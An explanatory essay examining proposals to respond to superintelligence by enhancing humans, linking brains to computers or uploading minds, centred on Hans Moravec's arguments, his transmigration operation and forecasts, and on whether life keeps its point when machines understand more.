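# Would humans merge with machines? Enhancement and uploading as responses to superintelligence

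## What would it mean to answer superintelligence by changing humans?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but many people expect someone will, and they disagree about how humans should respond. Most proposals concern the machine, such as giving it good aims, limiting what it can reach, or not building it. An older and smaller set of proposals would change humans instead. Doctors might raise human intelligence with genes or drugs, engineers might connect a brain to a computer, or someone might copy a person's whole mind into a computer. Connecting and copying both count as merging, which means any lasting union of a human mind with machine intelligence.

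The definition of superintelligence comes, with small changes, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does, such as holding a live conversation. His definition allows any material, including a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so a human whose brain had changed enough would also qualify. It also leaves open whether a superintelligence has any experiences, so a person could in principle become one and feel nothing.

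The usual argument that machines would get so far ahead is older still. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

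In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest.

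The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that it could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation of machines leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the gains compound to about 21 per cent in total, far less than the distance from mouse to human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that the intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue it. If Thorstad is right, people have more time to change themselves and perhaps less far to go. But the question of whether to change humans would still arise for any machine that far surpassed human ability, however slowly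 it got there.

### Four places for humans

Suppose superintelligent machines do exist. Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers says little about extinction, which is obviously bad from a self-interested point of view. Under isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. He compares this to a country that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere, and expects many people to dislike it. Isolation may also be hard to maintain. A commenter on *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, an online summary of the paper, pointed out that a species that has built AI once can build it again, so the isolated humans would need permanent limits on technology or on intelligence itself.

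Inferiority means that humans live alongside machines that surpass them. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human masters. Such a mind would do a year of human thinking in about half a minute. Chalmers also objects that life as an inferior would lose much of its significance. He grants that the arrangement would look better if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

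That leaves integration, and the preference for being a peer explains why it demands so much. A peer of a superintelligence has to be superintelligent, and someone who only consults the machine or reads its answers on a better screen is still its inferior. Chalmers adds that living tissue probably has limits on speed and that the brain's architecture may also limit thought, so if we want to match nonbiological systems, we will in the long run "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". This could happen before the machines arrive, with enhanced humans as the first AI+, or afterwards, perhaps because people had designed the machines to value human enhancement.

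The reasoning from "peer" to "superintelligent" is nearly a matter of definition, and the claim about biological limits is at least plausible. The rejection of inferiority is much weaker, because Chalmers states a preference without arguing for it at length. A reader who thinks that a good life does not depend on being anyone's equal could accept inferiority, the third option, and have no need for the fourth. His speed objection concerns whether the two sides could deal with each other at all, which surely depends on what the machines want as well as how fast they think.

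The options also describe humanity as if everyone would share the same outcome. In Vinge's most hopeful scenario, some humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unaltered kindly. In Chalmers's terms, this is integration for some people and inferiority for the rest.

### Three routes to integration

Chalmers groups most changes to the brain as "brain enhancement" and treats uploading separately. Making brain implants a third category is more useful, because the three routes differ in how much of the person stays biologically alive.

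Biological enhancement raises human intelligence through genes, drugs or other changes to living tissue, and the person stays wholly biological. It should improve abilities humans already have, such as memory or reasoning. A genetic change made before birth, however, would benefit the child rather than the adult who was worried about machines. Cleverer people might also find further ways to make people cleverer, so Good's feedback loop could begin with humans. Because living tissue has limits, Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage".

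A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. The living brain stays in place, but the device changes how information gets in and out. The person is supposed to gain direct use of outside memory, computation or an AI system, without the delay of typing and reading. The gain depends heavily on how much information the link can carry. In 1993, Vinge guessed that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus, and that engineers might not need to choose the target neurons precisely. He thought a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked far harder, and he wondered about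 putting the electrodes into an animal embryo so that the brain would grow up around them.

Chalmers counts a person with an implant as partly artificial, and he says the same of "extended minds", people whose thinking relies on sophisticated tools outside the skull. By that standard, a capable enough person with a good enough external computer would already be AI+, without surgery. The definition of merging is narrower because it requires a lasting union, but nobody has a sharp test for when a tool that someone uses all day has become part of that person's mind.

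Uploading moves or copies a particular person's mind into a computer. The usual proposal relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Chalmers describes several ways of doing it:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a model that simulates how neurons behave. The original brain does not survive.
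- In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes over its job and moves on to the next, until no living neurons are left.
- Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact. It might use a scanner that records a living brain in enough detail, and Chalmers saw no such scanner on the horizon in 2010.

An uploaded mind need not have any biological parts. A faithful copy of an ordinary human mind would not be superintelligent, and Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not produce a more intelligent system. The advantage of uploading is that the copy could then be run on faster hardware, run together with many other copies, or edited.

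Running a human mind faster may not make it much more capable. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. He suspected that the dog's mind would have to be rewired. This is why Chalmers recommends uploading followed by enhancement. Whether the person would survive uploading is a separate question, because the upload might not be conscious, or might be conscious but a different person.

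### From symbiosis to brain implants

The idea of a close partnership between brains and computers predates Good's paper. J. C. R. Licklider was a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that within a few years people and computing machines would be "coupled together very tightly" and would think as no human brain had thought before. His model was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

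Licklider's evidence was a record he tried to keep of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he saw them. In one case he needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, and then a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. The record of one man's work proves little, and Licklider said he hoped he was not typical. But he drew from it a division of labour in which computers would search, plot and calculate, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

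Licklider's coupling required computers that many users could share, larger memories, better programming languages and better input and output equipment, but no surgery. Most of what he wanted now sits on an office desk. He expected the partnership to be temporary and was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He saw working closely with computers as a way to spend the years before machines took the lead, whereas Chalmers's integration is supposed to be a way of living afterward.

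By the late 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing that people should leave the brain behind. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* covered both human and machine routes to greater-than-human intelligence. It listed four ways such intelligence might appear: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent; a large network, together with its users, could "wake up"; people could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman; or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called work on networks and human-computer links intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI.

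Vinge thought that intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier route to superintelligence than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving one should take less effort than working out what a mind is and building one from scratch. He believed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get a top score on any written intelligence test, and he proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. His prediction has held up poorly, as the most dramatic progress since then has come from AI. Some of his argument about the difficulty of AI was reasonable for its time, but a working brain turned out to be hard to extend.

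Vinge had also hoped to show that IA was safer, but by the end of the essay he had given that up. One early reader told him that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He added that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a mind built from scratch might well be more benign than an amplified human one.

For a long time the subject received little funding. Chalmers observed in 2010 that most discussion of the singularity, the common name for the intelligence explosion and its aftermath, took place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. Funded companies later entered the field, including the implant maker Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016 with a declared long-term aim of uniting humans with AI.

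### Could people merge, would they, and should they?

Writers on merging often slide from one of these questions to another. Vinge does it openly when he says that if the singularity can happen, it will. His reason is that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first.

This is a serious argument about AI, but it applies to merging only if merged humans outperform the machine alone. If the machine does as well without them, competition gives a firm or an army a reason to buy the machine but not to merge people with it, so anyone who wants to merge will need some other motive.

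Bostrom distinguished more carefully between what can happen and what will. He wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, and that even then they don't show when. Timing matters a great deal for merging, because a method of uploading that takes another century of human research might be possible and still arrive too late to be an answer to superintelligence, unless the machines themselves develop it sooner. Chalmers separates obstacles of capacity from obstacles of motivation, and thinks motivation is more likely to stop an intelligence explosion. The same distinction applies to a person who could have an implant and decides against it.

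Whether people should merge is a separate question that neither engineering nor a forecast of demand can settle. People might merge under pressure from rivals even if each would have preferred that nobody did. They might also forgo merging when it would have been good for them, out of fear or because they could not afford it. The answer may also depend on whose good is considered. Chalmers argues for integration from the standpoint of someone deciding about his own future. Every member of Vinge's sinister elite could have decided correctly from that standpoint, and the result could still be bad for everyone else.

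## Why did Hans Moravec think humans should leave the brain behind?

Hans Moravec worked at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, where he tried to get robots to see and move around. From 1976 onwards he also wrote about moving human minds into computers, most famously in his book *Mind Children* (1988). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines will surpass humans in every field, and will then keep improving faster and faster.
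2. Human biology cannot improve at anything like that speed.
3. Some people want to live for a very long time so that they can explore and discover things.
4. A long life spent watching machines make discoveries that one cannot understand would defeat that purpose.
5. So people who want such a life should take on the machines' form, by moving their minds out of their brains.

Moravec reworked the same few passages for more than a decade, and the reason he gave for uploading became more serious. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1976 and revised in 1978, he offered it as an extra possibility "for the egomaniacs among us". In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) described people with "very egocentric world views" who expected medicine to extend their lives, looked forward to a few eons of exploring the universe, and disliked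 being upstaged by their own creations.

By 1986 Moravec had dropped the joke. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) called uploading a real and highly desirable possibility. He offered it as his answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area and shut them out of the interesting developments. In the best-known version of the argument, *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) wrote that long life "loses much of its point" if people must spend it "staring stupidly" at machines that explain their discoveries in "baby-talk".

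Both the 1978 and 1989 versions of the argument begin with "some of us", so it applies only to people who already want to live for eons. Moravec's forecasts could not show whether a long life loses its point in that way, because that depends on what makes life worth living.

### Why machines would pull ahead

Part of Moravec's case came from evolution. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed their intelligence separately, so he inferred that intelligence does not depend on an improbable leap. He also compared the pace of evolution with that of engineering. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about 300 million more to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, as he saw it, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so by analogy they ought to have truly smart ones by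 2010. The analogy is loose, because he chose the milestones himself and gave no reason why the next one should also take thirty years.

His calculation in *After Life* is much better. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had written programs that did similar work. About a million cells send its results to the brain, each roughly ten times a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. A computer would therefore need

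1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

to match the retina. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. This was about a million times the power of a desktop computer. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold gain would take forty.

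The compromise factor is close to a guess, but with prices falling that fast, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years. Moravec later raised the estimate tenfold. He expected the machines to keep improving after they matched people, through the feedback loop Good had described.

Moravec argued that the brain could not improve as quickly as machines, because human bodies evolve through sex and death over generations, while engineers can redesign a machine whenever they have a better idea. He also pointed out that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, whereas computer components already managed billions, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever close the gap. This second argument is weaker, since by his own estimate a brain built from those slow neurons did the work of 10,000 Cray 2s, then the fastest commercial supercomputers.

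Moravec argued against relying on genetic engineering to speed biology up. He said that designing better humans this way amounts to building robots out of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, tolerates radiation badly, and rules out many useful materials. He thought that by the time anyone could design a superhuman, engineers would also be building robots from whatever material suited the job, including living tissue, and the superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". In 1978 he had also said that second-rate superhumans would threaten ordinary people just as much as first-rate ones.

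Surgeons might instead transplant a person's brain into a robot body. Unlike a genetic change made before birth, this would benefit the person who asked for it, and it could fix most physical limitations. But it would not remove what Moravec called our biggest handicap, "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". So he asked whether the mind could get out of the brain as well.

### The transmigration operation

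Moravec called his answer "transmigration", an old word for a soul's passage into another body. In the 1978 version, the operation goes like this:

1. The patient lies awake, with only the skull numbed, next to a computer that could run a human mind but has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and picks a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain.
2. The surgeon scans the structure and chemistry of the clump without damaging it, writes a program that models how the clump behaves, and starts the program on a small part of the computer.
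3. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons receive, and the surgeon and the patient check that the simulation is accurate.
4. The surgeon inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and hands the patient a button. While the patient presses it, the program does the clump's job. When the patient lets go, the neurons take over again. The patient should notice no difference.
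5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the neurons.
6. The surgeon repeats all this with the neighbouring clumps until no brain is left, then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

Moravec assumed in 1978 that the brain has 40 billion neurons, so the surgeon would have to handle 400 million clumps. Even at one clump per second, this would take almost thirteen years. In the 1989 version, the surgeon works through the brain in layers. Electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the living tissue while the patient holds the button, and a screen highlights any mismatch between the tissue and the program so the surgeon can correct it. When the hand lifts out of the empty skull, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and dark, then wakes in the new body.

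The operation goes slowly so that the patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought, while the brain disappears. The button also lets the patient back out of any step that feels wrong. But the button only tests whether the patient notices a change, and a patient who notices nothing might still not have survived. The operation also assumes a great deal of scientific progress, including a scanner that can read living tissue in full detail and, as Moravec added in 1989, "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture".

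In 1986 he offered alternatives for squeamish readers. A machine could scan the whole brain at once and build a copy. Or surgeons could cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves, and connect the cut ends to a computer. The computer would learn from the messages passing between the halves, begin to add its own, and take over lost functions as the brain faded with age. He also imagined a computer that someone wears like a pair of glasses for most of a lifetime, until it can imitate its wearer well enough to carry on after the wearer's death.

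Moravec presented these more or less as alternatives, but they copy very different things. The wearable computer would learn mainly from what its owner did and said, perhaps with some brainwave recordings. Moravec suggested it might fool the owner's friends on the telephone, but it could do that without reproducing much of what went on inside the owner's head. It is not whole brain emulation, and it is hard to see why it would comfort anyone who feared death.

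### What the uploaded person could do

The new computer has a speed control, which surgeons had kept on "slow" to match the old brain. The patient can now turn it up and think a thousand times faster. The patient can also read and edit the program, run several copies of it, or store one on tape in case of an accident. A laser could send the program to another planet, and the traveller could later send the new memories home.

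Moravec thought that at a thousand times normal speed, a month would feel like almost a century, and a person could study the theory of a broken machine before reaching out to touch it. He worried that boredom might paralyse the same person. One of the first edits would therefore be to change when boredom sets in, and after that short-term and long-term memory would need to grow. To use the speed control, then, the person would have to start changing their own character almost at once.

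Merging memories would change people even more. If engineers understood mind programs well enough, two copies of one person, or two different people, could combine what they had learned. No one could carry all of civilisation's knowledge, so everyone would have to choose what to keep in mind. Other people would often have better skills, and Moravec thought the incentive to replace one's own skills with those would be overwhelming. In the long run, people would mostly remember things that had happened to someone else. In 1978 he admitted that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy" and that "larger, communal egos" would take its place.

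Moravec's argument starts with egocentric people who want to do the exploring themselves, and oddly ends with a community in which nobody in particular does. Moravec didn't see this as a drawback, and pointed out that people already pick up skills and attitudes from one another all their lives. But someone who wanted to upload for the reason he gave, to take part personally, would have good reason to stop well before that stage, though Moravec predicted that the incentives would make it hard to stop.

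### Heirs, and the futility of stopping

Both of Moravec's 1978 essays discuss uploading after a longer passage in which machines outcompete humans, an outcome he approves of. Uploading was never his main answer to superintelligence. He argued that machines would be cheaper to make and maintain than people, could work without rest, and could live in open space. In a mixed society, humans would increasingly become a "parasitic drag". Communities with more machines and fewer people would expand faster, until the share of people approached zero and a descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, inherited the universe.

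He thought that this might not be as bad as it sounds, because people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture. He expected that the machines would probably keep the information in human minds and genes, and could even rebuild a human community if they had some reason to. According to an excerpt in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he told the writer Charles Platt in 1995 that our extinction in our present form was "the best thing we could hope for". Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* records his proposal to support people still alive in the meantime by taxing robot-run industries and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. In Chalmers's terms, these people would be in a position of inferiority, though with a generous income.

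Moravec argued that people could not simply decline to build such machines and so avoid choosing between becoming one and being left behind. He thought that societies compete much as organisms do, and that those that automate will be richer and expand faster. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he wrote in 1978, it would soon fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, it would almost certainly go extinct in the long term, because people would be unprepared for a deadly virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun. In another excerpt from the 1995 interview at Elon University, he compared progress to natural evolution, as something "inflicted on people".

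Moravec's argument about a single country is serious, and Vinge later made much the same one. His argument about a worldwide halt is weaker. The sun will last for billions of years, so its death is a reason to develop technology eventually, not to hurry. A virus could come much sooner, but people may be able to deal with one without first building machines that surpass them in everything. Moravec also skipped intermediate cases, such as rival countries agreeing to slow one kind of research for a few decades. That might be very hard to arrange, but calling a worldwide halt an "evil and unlikely miracle", as he did, doesn't show that a limited agreement would fail.

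### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion without relying on a race. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, began with illness and old age. The average life had grown from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. He argued that even people in perfect health would eventually reach the limits of their brains. He cited Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments on memory and found that no one learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for long. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held at the time.

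Minsky concluded that people would need larger minds as well as longer lives. Engineers might begin by putting millions of tiny electrodes into the corpus callosum, and would go on to replace every part of the brain. He thought a replacement part would only need to reproduce the original's effects on other parts, because living systems have evolved to ignore most of the fine detail at lower levels. He granted that this meant "making ourselves into machines", and he had no patience with philosophers who said a machine could never be conscious.

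Minsky's argument, if it works at all, would work even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because human memory would still be limited. It is therefore stronger than Moravec's in one respect, but it also gives people no special reason to match the machines or to hurry. The memory figures are weak evidence too. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble real life, and a person who remembers few bits may still understand a great deal.

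Asked whether machines would replace us, Minsky rejected the division into "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's phrase "mind-children", and wrote that robots would inherit the earth but that "they will be our children". This confuses the hope of surviving with the hope of leaving descendants. Someone whose brain is replaced piece by piece hopes to still be there at the end, whereas a parent does not live longer by having a child. Moravec had distinguished the two hopes, offering uploading precisely to people who were not content to leave heirs. People still confuse them. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner where the host, as one guest paraphrased him, told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because people could upload themselves instead.

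When Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years would be boring and what would happen if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends, however, told him they could use many centuries. These informal polls suggest that premise 3 describes the kind of people who write about uploading better than it describes people in general.

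### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec made many forecasts, and they did not all fail or succeed together.

| Date of forecast | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, revised 1978 | Machines that think as well as humans begin to appear in about 10 years | They did not |
| 1978 | Truly smart machines by 2010 | They did not arrive |
| 1989 | Affordable general-purpose robots by about 2000 | They did not arrive |
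| 1989 | A supercomputer with the power of a brain in a little over 20 years | Several exceeded 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s |
| 1989 | The same power in a personal computer in 40 years | Cheap hardware got there roughly on time |

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained his early misses by saying that he had first assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and then one on the scale of the weapons laboratories, but neither happened. That explains his ten-year forecast fairly well, but it does not excuse the date of 2010, which he based on evolution and did not tie to any budget. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), a teasing interviewer had him explain why human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away ten years later, much like fusion power. He asked for patience and added that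 fusion now seemed only ten years off.

The hardware forecasts have done far better. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), drafted with the help of language models, calls the prediction of about 10 trillion operations per second for about $1,000 remarkably accurate. Journalists now often credit Moravec with predicting human-level AI for 2028, as Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) does in its title. But the forty-year forecast in *After Life* was for hardware. Moravec discussed software separately, and his expectation that the AI industry would have "superb intellectual capabilities" for sale by about 2030 doesn't look foolish today.

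Moravec was wrong about how AI software would develop. In 1989 he thought that artificial neural networks were best at the simple kind of learning that slugs do, and he expected work on robots to bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Instead, neural networks learned to write, program and reason while robots lagged behind. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese summary of a recent interview with him, reports that he had expected people to code an advanced AI's abilities module by module, and had not expected networks to develop their abilities from data. He came closer in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published with one of his papers, where he said that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

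Premise 1 looks much stronger than it did in 1989, even if most of his early dates were wrong. Uploading has not made similar progress. Moravec could plot a century of computer prices, but in these essays he drew no similar curve for brain scanners, and he never estimated when his robot surgeon might be ready. In 2026 he was 77 and spent most of the day in a reclining chair because of a severe muscle disease. Infobae reports that he told *New York* magazine his 1988 forecast was more or less on track and that he was "a spectator, at this point". He passes the time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear energy, spaceships and AI.

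### What the conclusion still needs

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply that a biological human will be left behind and will mind, but not that the person who comes out of the operating room is the one who went in, or that whoever comes out can keep up.

Moravec saw that his case for uploading needed an account of personal identity, and he offered one in 1986. He contrasted "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of living matter, with "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. If the process survives, he wrote, the person survives, and "the rest is mere jelly". Uploading gives people what he promised only if something like pattern identity is true, and many philosophers think it is false.

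Moravec did much less to close the second gap. In the 1976 essay he said only that if people could switch to the machines' faster way of evolving, they should be able to compete. But a faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original, and a thousandfold speed-up is no advantage over machines that already run that fast. The uploaded person would have to redesign their own mind as quickly as the machines redesigned theirs, while starting from a design that evolved for other purposes. Moravec's argument about competition also applies to uploads. If human bodies are a drag on a society of machines, the human parts of an uploaded mind may be a drag too, as he came to argue in a later essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace".

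Moravec put the difficulty more bluntly in another essay, a passage of which the economist Robin Hanson posted to a mailing list in *Re: Moravec article available* (2000). In the long run, Moravec wrote, "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. An uploaded explorer who refused those changes would end up listening to baby-talk again. One who accepted them all might keep up, but the more they changed, the less reason there would be to think they were still the person who had wanted to explore the universe.

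## Does a long life lose its point when machines understand more than we can?

Moravec's case for uploading rests on the claim that a very long life would lose much of its point beside machines that explained their discoveries in baby-talk. It isn't clear what the listener would have lost. Moravec complained at different times about being talked down to, shut out and upstaged, so the claim could mean any of three things:

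- People no longer understand the best discoveries.
- People no longer contribute to them.
- People are no longer the cleverest minds around.

Each loss can occur without the others. A physics student can understand relativity without having contributed to it. A builder who helps dig the tunnel for a particle accelerator contributes to discoveries that he may never understand. Almost everyone knows somebody cleverer, and being less clever than someone else doesn't prevent a person from understanding or contributing.

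The losses also call for different remedies. Someone who wants to understand needs a good enough mind and a good teacher, while someone who wants to contribute must be able to do something the machines have not already done. Someone who wants to be the cleverest has to beat every machine and every other person, so merging could satisfy at most one such person at a time.

### Being outranked

Chess and Go players have already lost first place to machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired in 2019, telling reporters that even if he became the number one player, he would no longer be at the top. For him, rank does seem to have been a large part of the point of playing.

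Most chess players never had a top rank to lose, and people kept playing even after their phones could beat them. Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, twenty-five years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Many of those accounts are surely idle, and a pandemic and a popular television drama probably explain much of the boom.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to score each move, comparing the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. Once such programs appeared, players also tried new moves more often, and those new moves became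 more closely associated with good play. The study didn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the game more, and a player who simply copied a program's openings would also score well. Still, these professionals had a stronger player to learn from, and they did more than watch it play.

Games are a favourable case, though, because tournaments ban computer help, so a human champion still wins something. Science has no separate competition for humans, and once a machine has found a cure for a disease, no person can be the first to find it.

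### Having nothing left to add

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried about this in his essays on "fun theory", which asks what would make life worth living after technology had solved today's problems. One of them, *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), is about the Culture, the spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its human citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and can have almost anything they ask for. Superintelligent Minds run the large ships and the cities.

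Yudkowsky thinks these people have too little to do. A Mind provides whatever they want. Their games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences, and they do not seem to get any smarter as they age. They justify their comfortable lives by helping less advanced civilisations, although the Minds could do that better and faster. The Minds do not need them, but "the humans need to be needed". He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight the White Witch while a magical lion does the work that matters.

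Yudkowsky's worry is about contribution. He doesn't much mind being outranked, since he believes the universe is so large that it already contains minds far greater than his. He objects to a greater mind entering the same playing field as humans and taking over the role of "main character". He wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. In the meantime, he thinks the first superintelligence should have no experiences, if possible, partly so that it doesn't take over that role.

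A commenter on the essay pointed out that, among six billion people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible. That person could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a Mind would. Preventing this would mean limiting one person's intelligence because the others were not ready, which the commenter called "an odd moral stance". Yudkowsky's remedy therefore works only if people grow at roughly the same speed, or if the fast ones agree not to interfere.

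Yudkowsky's argument is also too weak to establish Moravec's conclusion. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. Many probably would, but a life can be well worth living even if some alternative would be better.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues more generally that automation can cut the link between what people do and what goes well in the world. This threatens achievement, which requires a person's own skill and effort. A patient cured by a machine benefits greatly but has not achieved anything. Danaher considers turning people into cyborgs so that they can stay involved, but ends up preferring a life built largely around games and other virtual pursuits.

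In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers an extreme version of the problem, a world where technology can do nearly everything people want done. Jobs disappear, and so do the reasons for many hobbies. There is little point in going to the gym if a pill keeps everyone fit, or in studying if a machine can put the knowledge straight into the brain. Parents would even find it hard to justify doing some of the work of raising children if a robot did it better.

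Bostrom thinks people would still have a good deal to live for. They could feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they take on to have something to do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but has chosen the goal of getting it there with clubs, and no machine can do that for the golfer. Other people can also give us purposes. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take his place. Some traditions and promises also have to be kept by a particular person or community.

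All this seems enough for a good life, and the value of love, play and beauty never depended on their usefulness to science. It offers less to Moravec's explorer, who wanted to be the first to find out how the universe works. He could avoid the machines' answers and work things out for himself, as students do with textbook problems. I suspect many people would enjoy that for centuries, though it isn't what the explorer wanted to do.

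Moravec expected most people to stop contributing. In the interview with Blair, from about 1993, he said he saw "no alternative but retirement", and that the trick was to handle it gracefully. He saw no point in pushing people to work harder when even the best of them couldn't match the machines. The comparison with retirement is useful because plenty of retired people live well without producing anything. Moravec also wanted some of the new wealth to pay for teaching machines, and eventually personal robot tutors, in poor countries whose people would not need an education for work. He evidently thought learning could be good for people even if they never added to what the machines knew.

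### Failing to understand

The remaining concern is understanding, which was the main subject of the remark about baby-talk. The obvious objection is that nearly everyone already lives without understanding the best discoveries. Few people can follow a paper on quantum field theory, and most of the physicists who can couldn't follow one on immunology. If a life needed that kind of understanding to have a point, hardly any life would ever have had one.

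Moravec could reply that some humans understand today's science, while in his future no human could understand the machines' discoveries, however much they studied. This matters to people who take pride in what humanity knows, but less to someone who wants to understand things personally, since a lawyer knows no more physics because a physicist has mastered it. Still, the lawyer could have studied physics and perhaps still can. People in Moravec's future would have lost that possibility, which is a real loss even for those who would never have used it.

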